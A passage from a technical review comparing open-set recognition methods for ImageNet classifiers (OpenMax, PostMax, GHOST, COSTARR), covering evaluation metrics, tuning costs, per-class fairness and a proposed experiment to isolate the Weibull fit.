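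Van den Bergh and colleagues rely mainly on the area under the CCR curve and on operational accuracy, but they still report AUROC because it is easier to interpret and isolates the rejection rule from the classifier. They also tuned on the area under the CCR curve. Bisgin and colleagues had rejected this in 2024 because the curves of some methods stop before reaching low FPRs, so the areas cover different ranges, and because an area doesn't help anyone choose a threshold. *COSTARR* also uses operational accuracy. It sets the threshold with ImageNetV2, a newer collection of photographs of the known classes, and tests on plants and other images from outside ImageNet.

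The critics' clearest example is P1 in 2024, where max-logit had an AUROC of 96.9% and OpenMax 92.0%, but OpenMax's CCR at 0.1% FPR was twice max-logit's. The metrics disagree because max-logit is better than OpenMax at loose thresholds but worse at strict ones, and AUROC averages over the whole FPR range, nine tenths of which lies above 10%. Wrong labels explain little of the disagreement, since OpenMax labelled 69.0% of known images correctly before any rejection and max-logit 67.8%. A detection rate at 0.1% FPR that ignored labels would probably have favoured OpenMax too.

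P3 is a better example of the objection about labels. On the 2026 network, max-logit has a higher AUROC than MSP (87.7% against 86.4%), but MSP has the higher CCR at both 1% and 10% FPR and a slightly larger area under the CCR curve (78.1% against 77.9%). Unlike CCR, AUROC penalises MSP for rejecting mislabelled known images, as it does in OpenOOD.

AUROC can also overstate OpenMax's performance, because it doesn't measure classification accuracy on known images. On P1 in 2026, OpenMax has a marginally higher AUROC than max-logit (98.7% against 98.5%) but a smaller area under the CCR curve (76.5% against 76.8%). OpenMax's relabelling had lowered accuracy on known images from 77.4% to 77.0%.

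AUROC alone is a poor basis for choosing a method, as critics say, but CCR at 0.1% FPR is unreliable when it depends on eight images. The full curve, or CCR at several FPRs with enough test images for each, is more informative than any single number. A system that can tolerate accepting 10% of unknowns may need a different rule from one that can tolerate only 0.1%.

### What the tuning requires

Testing the 140 combinations takes a modest amount of computation. Because α doesn't affect the Weibull fit, they need only 28 sets of curves, or about 4,200 fits for the 151 classes of P3. The network doesn't need retraining.

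The data requirement is harder to meet. On the three protocols, the validation sets contain between about 7,900 and 24,500 images of known unknowns. MSP and max-logit need only a threshold, which a developer can set from known images alone, for instance by accepting 95% of them. Setting a threshold for a particular FPR requires unknown images, for OpenMax as well as for MSP and max-logit. Of the five scoring rules van den Bergh and colleagues compared, only OpenMax needed a search.

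Without known unknowns to tune on, a developer could choose a small tail and a large multiplier. On P2 and P3, this choice came within 4 points of the tuned CCR at 10% FPR or exceeded it. It is safe mainly because it leaves softmax almost unchanged. Large tails helped on P1 but are risky to choose without tuning, because a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 2.3 can turn the best setting into the worst.

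Known unknowns can be used to train the network instead of to tune OpenMax. On P2 in the 2026 study, tuned OpenMax on an ordinary network had an AUROC of 83.4%. MSP on the extra-class network had 84.5%, but required another 31,800 training images and a new training run. Max-logit on the ordinary network reached 87.8% without any known unknowns. Tuned OpenMax on an ordinary network had a higher AUROC than max-logit on only one of the three protocols, P1, and only with the 2026 network, by 0.2 points. A stronger reason to tune OpenMax is its CCR on P1 at FPRs of 1% or less, which was the highest in both studies.

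## Methods that replace the per-class Weibull fit

Three later methods also work on an already trained classifier but drop OpenMax's per-class Weibull curves. PostMax fits one curve for all classes, while GHOST and COSTARR fit none. MetaMax keeps the Weibull and changes only the scores it is fitted to. Each of the first three methods changes several things at once, so none isolates the effect of dropping the per-class Weibull fit, but their results still give a fairly good idea of where the gains over MSP and max-logit come from.

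### PostMax: one curve for all classes

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024) introduced PostMax in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*. It divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector:

ℓ(x) = maxⱼ vⱼ / ‖φ(x)‖

PostMax fits a single generalised Pareto distribution to the ℓ values of all correctly classified training images. It scores a new image by the distribution's cumulative probability at that image's ℓ, and rejects the image if the score is low.

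Extreme value theory supports this distribution for values above a high threshold. PostMax sets the threshold at about the smallest ℓ in the training data, so it fits the distribution to the full range of values instead of a tail. This means there is no tail size to choose, but the theoretical reason for using this distribution no longer applies.

The fit can't explain PostMax's results. It applies the same increasing function to every class, which doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so AUROC, FPR95 and CCR at a fixed FPR stay the same. Operational accuracy doesn't change either, because a threshold chosen on validation scores shifts with the scores. The only exception is that inputs below the curve's starting point become tied, since they all get a score of 0.

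The curve makes the score easier to read, since a score of 0.05 means that roughly 5% of the correctly classified training images had a lower ℓ. But ImageNet supplies about a million training values, so counting the lower ones would give almost the same percentage.

The gain must therefore come from dividing the logit by ‖φ‖, the length of the feature vector. Without the bias that most networks add, the logit for class j is vⱼ = ‖φ‖ · ‖Wⱼ‖ · cos αⱼ, where αⱼ is the angle between the feature vector and the class's weight vector Wⱼ. Dividing by ‖φ‖ leaves ‖Wⱼ‖ cos αⱼ, so PostMax is close to a plain threshold on cosine similarity. It discards the feature length that made max-logit work well for Vaze and colleagues.

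Discarding the feature vector's length can help because Cruz and colleagues found that networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes often give unknown images longer feature vectors. In one class, the average length was 3.48 for known images and between 5.26 and 5.92 for unknown images that the network assigned to the same class. The average ℓ, which is the logit divided by this length, was 2.64 for the known images and at most 1.84 for the unknown ones. Multiplying the two averages gives logits of about 9.2 for the known images and 8.2 to 10.0 for the unknown ones, so max-logit could hardly separate them. This example uses only 20 images from each dataset.

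On Hiera-H, a large transformer, PostMax's AUROC was 4 to 7 points higher than MSP's on all seven unknown datasets. Max-logit did worse than MSP on all seven, so its advantage over MSP on smaller networks evidently doesn't carry over to every large one.

A higher AUROC didn't always lead to better decisions. In one experiment, Cruz and colleagues set the thresholds on unknown classes that were easy to reject, then tested on hard ones. PostMax had a higher AUROC than MSP (77% against 73%) but handled fewer images correctly (63.4% against 67.3%). The validation data contained equal numbers of known and unknown images, but the test data had about five unknown images for each known one, so a threshold that was too permissive caused especially many errors.

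PostMax is also less reliable on other networks. In *COSTARR*, PostMax with a ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 72.2% on NINCO, below MSP's 76.8% and roughly level with max-logit's 72.9%. NINCO contains 5,879 images that its creators checked individually to make sure they contain no ImageNet class.

If unknown images have shorter feature vectors than known ones on some network, Cruz and colleagues suggest multiplying by the length instead of dividing. Checking this requires known unknowns, which PostMax otherwise needs only to set a threshold. The choice of L1, L2 or L∞ norm for the length made no difference in their test on Hiera-H.

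### GHOST: a scale for every feature

*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for abandoning extreme value models. The fits depend on a few extreme images that may be mislabelled, the settings take a lot of work to tune, and reducing a feature vector to one distance loses information.

The first reason holds for small tails. One bad image makes up 5% of a tail of 20 and is probably its most extreme point. In a class of 1,000 images, a single value ten standard deviations from the mean raises the standard deviation by only about 5%.

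For each class k and each feature d, GHOST stores the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the correctly classified training images. It then adds up how unusual each feature of a new image is for the predicted class, and divides the largest logit by the total:

s = Σ_d |φ_d − μ_{k,d}| / σ_{k,d},  γ = v_k / s

GHOST rejects the image if γ is below a threshold. It has no tail size, distance multiplier or number of revised ranks, and it never changes a label.

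GHOST keeps the per-class scale but drops the Weibull curve and does not replace it with another curve. It uses only means and standard deviations, and although the G stands for "Gaussian", no step evaluates a Gaussian probability.

An invented example shows how the three scores change with the length of the feature vector. Suppose class A has 100 features, each with a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1. An ordinary image of the class has half its features at 1.4 and half at 0.6. The other rows are for the same vector multiplied by 0.5, 2 and 100.

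| Feature vector | Max-logit | PostMax, before the fit | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half length | 5 | 0.93 | 0.050 |
| Ordinary image | 10 | 0.93 | 0.125 |
| Double length | 20 | 0.93 | 0.100 |
| 100 times the length | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.051 |

Max-logit always gives the longer vector a higher score, PostMax gives all four the same score, and GHOST gives the highest score to vectors of ordinary length. GHOST should therefore depend less on whether unknown images have long or short feature vectors.

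The last row also shows a gap in the theory. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that γ falls with distance from the class mean, as Bendale and Boult's proof requires. But the logit can grow along with s. In this example, γ therefore never drops below 0.05 as vectors get longer, so a threshold of 0.04 would accept arbitrarily long vectors.

The supplement to *GHOST* reports that, on a ViT-H transformer, GHOST's AUROC on NINCO was 91%, compared with 84% for KNN, 83% for MSP and 79% for max-logit. KNN did slightly better than GHOST on the easy unknown classes, 86% to 84%. The supplement describes KNN as significantly better on FPR95, but GHOST is ahead in six of the eight comparisons in its table.

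GHOST's advantage was smaller on DenseNet-121, an older and less accurate network. GHOST's AUROC on NINCO was 82%, against 79% for both MSP and max-logit, and on the easy unknown classes it was 2 points below max-logit. The supplement links these weaker results to DenseNet's feature distributions, 8.3% of which failed a statistical test for Gaussian shape, compared with 2.8% of ViT-H's. DenseNet's lower accuracy could be the cause instead.

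Rabinowitz and colleagues treat the 2.8% of feature distributions that failed the Gaussian test as what chance would produce at 95% confidence. That is a mistake, because their correction for multiple testing keeps the chance of even one false rejection below 5%. About 36,000 of the 1.28 million distributions are therefore notGaussian. The method still works well on ViT-H, presumably because it only requires a reasonable scale for each feature.

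Rabinowitz and colleagues also ran GHOST on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, where it reached 80.8% on near OOD and 90.8% on far OOD with a ViT-B-16 transformer. Both scores are higher than OpenMax's, but OpenMax ran on a ResNet-50, so the difference may be due to the network.

### Fairness between classes

A single threshold can hit some known classes much harder than others. If correct images of one class tend to get lower probabilities, MSP rejects more of them. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the CCR across classes divided by its mean. Lower is more even, and these values are for a threshold that accepts 10% of unknown images:

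| Network | Unknown images | GHOST | MSP | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | NINCO | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| ViT-H | OpenImage-O | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet-121 | NINCO | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| DenseNet-121 | easy unknown classes | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The ViT-H rows exaggerate the benefit of per-class scaling. GHOST also detects unknown images better there, which raises its mean CCR and so lowers the coefficient of variation even if the spread between classes stays the same. The last row is better evidence, because GHOST was no better than the other two methods at detection on those images, but its CCR was still more even across classes. Chance explains little of the variation, since sampling alone would give a coefficient of about 0.07 with 50 test images per class and a true CCR of 80% in every class.

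This comparison didn't include OpenMax. Its per-class curves might also even out differences between classes, although a fixed tail size makes OpenMax stricter for classes where the network makes more errors.

### COSTARR: similarity to a class mean

Features with a small weight for a class barely affect its logit, so an unknown image may activate them strongly and still get a high logit. *COSTARR* therefore concatenates the features φ with the products φ_d · W_{j,d}, which add up to the logit of the predicted class j. It takes the cosine similarity between this combined vector and its mean for the class, rescales the similarity to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the largest logit, rescaled to the same range.

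In one class on Hiera-H, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for unknown images assigned to the same class. The average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37, a much clearer separation.

In the ablation, the "features only" version assigns each image to the class whose mean feature vector is most similar, and thresholds that similarity. This is the plain cosine-distance threshold that Bendale and Boult left out in 2016. The table below gives the area under the curve of CCR against FPR, in percent, with NINCO as the unknown images.

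| Network | MSP | PostMax | Features only | Both vectors, no logit | Full COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.4 | 62.4 | 68.1 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 75.4 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| Hiera-H | 76.0 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

The features-only version beats MSP on all three networks, and also does so on the other three unknown datasets. It needs no curve, logits or per-class scale. The rest of COSTARR adds 1.5 to 2.7 points on ResNet-50 but less than 1 point on the two larger networks.

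Cosine distance works well on these networks even though it ignores vector length. Van den Bergh and colleagues count ignoring length as a weakness of OpenMax. The choice of distance matters, since MDS, which also measures distance from class means, did far worse than MSP on ImageNet in OpenOOD.

COSTARR is not always the most accurate method. With thresholds from OpenImage-O, MSP had the highest operational accuracy on the hard unknown classes on all five networks, for example 62.2% against 61.2% on Hiera-H. *COSTARR* attributes this to overlap between those classes and ImageNet. That plausibly explains some of the gap, but PostMax also had lower operational accuracy than MSP on the hard classes despite a better AUROC, so poorly transferred thresholds probably contribute too.

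### A verdict from the developers of OpenMax

*COSTARR* concludes that OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine are not much better than a good ordinary classifier. Two of its four authors, Terrance Boult and Walter Scheirer, helped develop the Extreme Value Machine, and Boult also worked on OpenMax. This conclusion carries some weight because they are dismissing their own earlier work, though they were also presenting a replacement.

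The evidence for this judgement is weaker than it appears. *COSTARR* tests neither method and relies on Vaze and colleagues, who did not rerun OpenMax on their improved networks. Cruz and colleagues exclude both methods from their comparison as "much worse". Rabinowitz and colleagues cite Bisgin and colleagues, but in that study OpenMax was the best of the simple post-processing rules on P1 at strict thresholds.

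Van den Bergh and colleagues made the first direct comparison. Their tuned OpenMax had a higher AUROC than PostMax on P1 (98.7% against 98.0%), but a lower one on P2 (by 4.8 points) and P3 (by 2.3 points). GHOST beat OpenMax on all three. At most, the P2 result justifies calling OpenMax "much worse".

### Which ingredient produces the gains

The GHOST paper doesn't test PostMax and the COSTARR paper doesn't test GHOST, but comparing results across the two is reasonable because both use the same ViT-H network and their AUROC values for MSP agree to within about half a point. These AUROC values are in percent. The GHOST column comes from the GHOST supplement, and the other columns come from the COSTARR supplement.

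| Unknown images | MSP | Max-logit | PostMax | GHOST | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 91.0 | 88.9 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 97.0 |
| NINCO | 82.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| OpenImage-O | 86.9 | 81.7 | 94.7 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| Textures | 86.7 | 85.8 | 92.5 | 91.6 | 94.2 |

PostMax's fit doesn't affect the ranking, so comparing PostMax with max-logit isolates the effect of dividing by feature length. On this network, the division adds 7 to 13 points. This is the cleanest result in the three papers, though none of them presents it as an ablation.

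GHOST and COSTARR both add information about the class mean. This raises AUROC by about 4 points over PostMax on NINCO and much less elsewhere, and GHOST is slightly worse than PostMax on Textures. GHOST and COSTARR score nearly the same on the first three datasets, although only GHOST gives each class its own scale. A per-class scale was Bendale and Boult's main reason for fitting separate models, but here it seems to add little to AUROC. It may matter more for fairness between classes.

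That inference is tentative, because GHOST and COSTARR also differ in how they measure distance and use the logit. Rabinowitz and colleagues don't report a version of GHOST with the same σ for every class, or one without the logit, though either would have been easy to run.

### The missing comparison

PostMax, GHOST and COSTARR don't use a per-class Weibull fit and still beat MSP on most large networks, so a good detector doesn't need one. These results don't show whether the fit helps *within* OpenMax, because each method also replaces the distance or the way it is combined with the logits.

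A direct test would change only the curve. It would keep OpenMax's class means, distances, revised ranks and final score, and replace the fitted w with an empirical version:

w(d) = max(0, 1 − (n/η)(1 − F(d/m)))

This is the earlier approximation to the Weibull weight with the multiplier m added, and F comes from counting training images. None of the three papers runs this test, and neither do the two studies that tuned OpenMax on ImageNet.

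If the two versions performed equally well after the same search over η, m and α, the Weibull fit would be unnecessary. If the fitted version did better, the next step would be to see where. A gain on images beyond the farthest training example would suggest that the Weibull helps by extrapolating, and a gain mainly in small classes would suggest that it helps by smoothing. Comparing the fitted version with a third version that uses one pooled curve for all classes would show how much the per-class scale helps.

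The experiment needs only a different function for w and a second pass over the settings, with no new network. P1 would be the best place to start because tuned OpenMax led MSP most clearly there.
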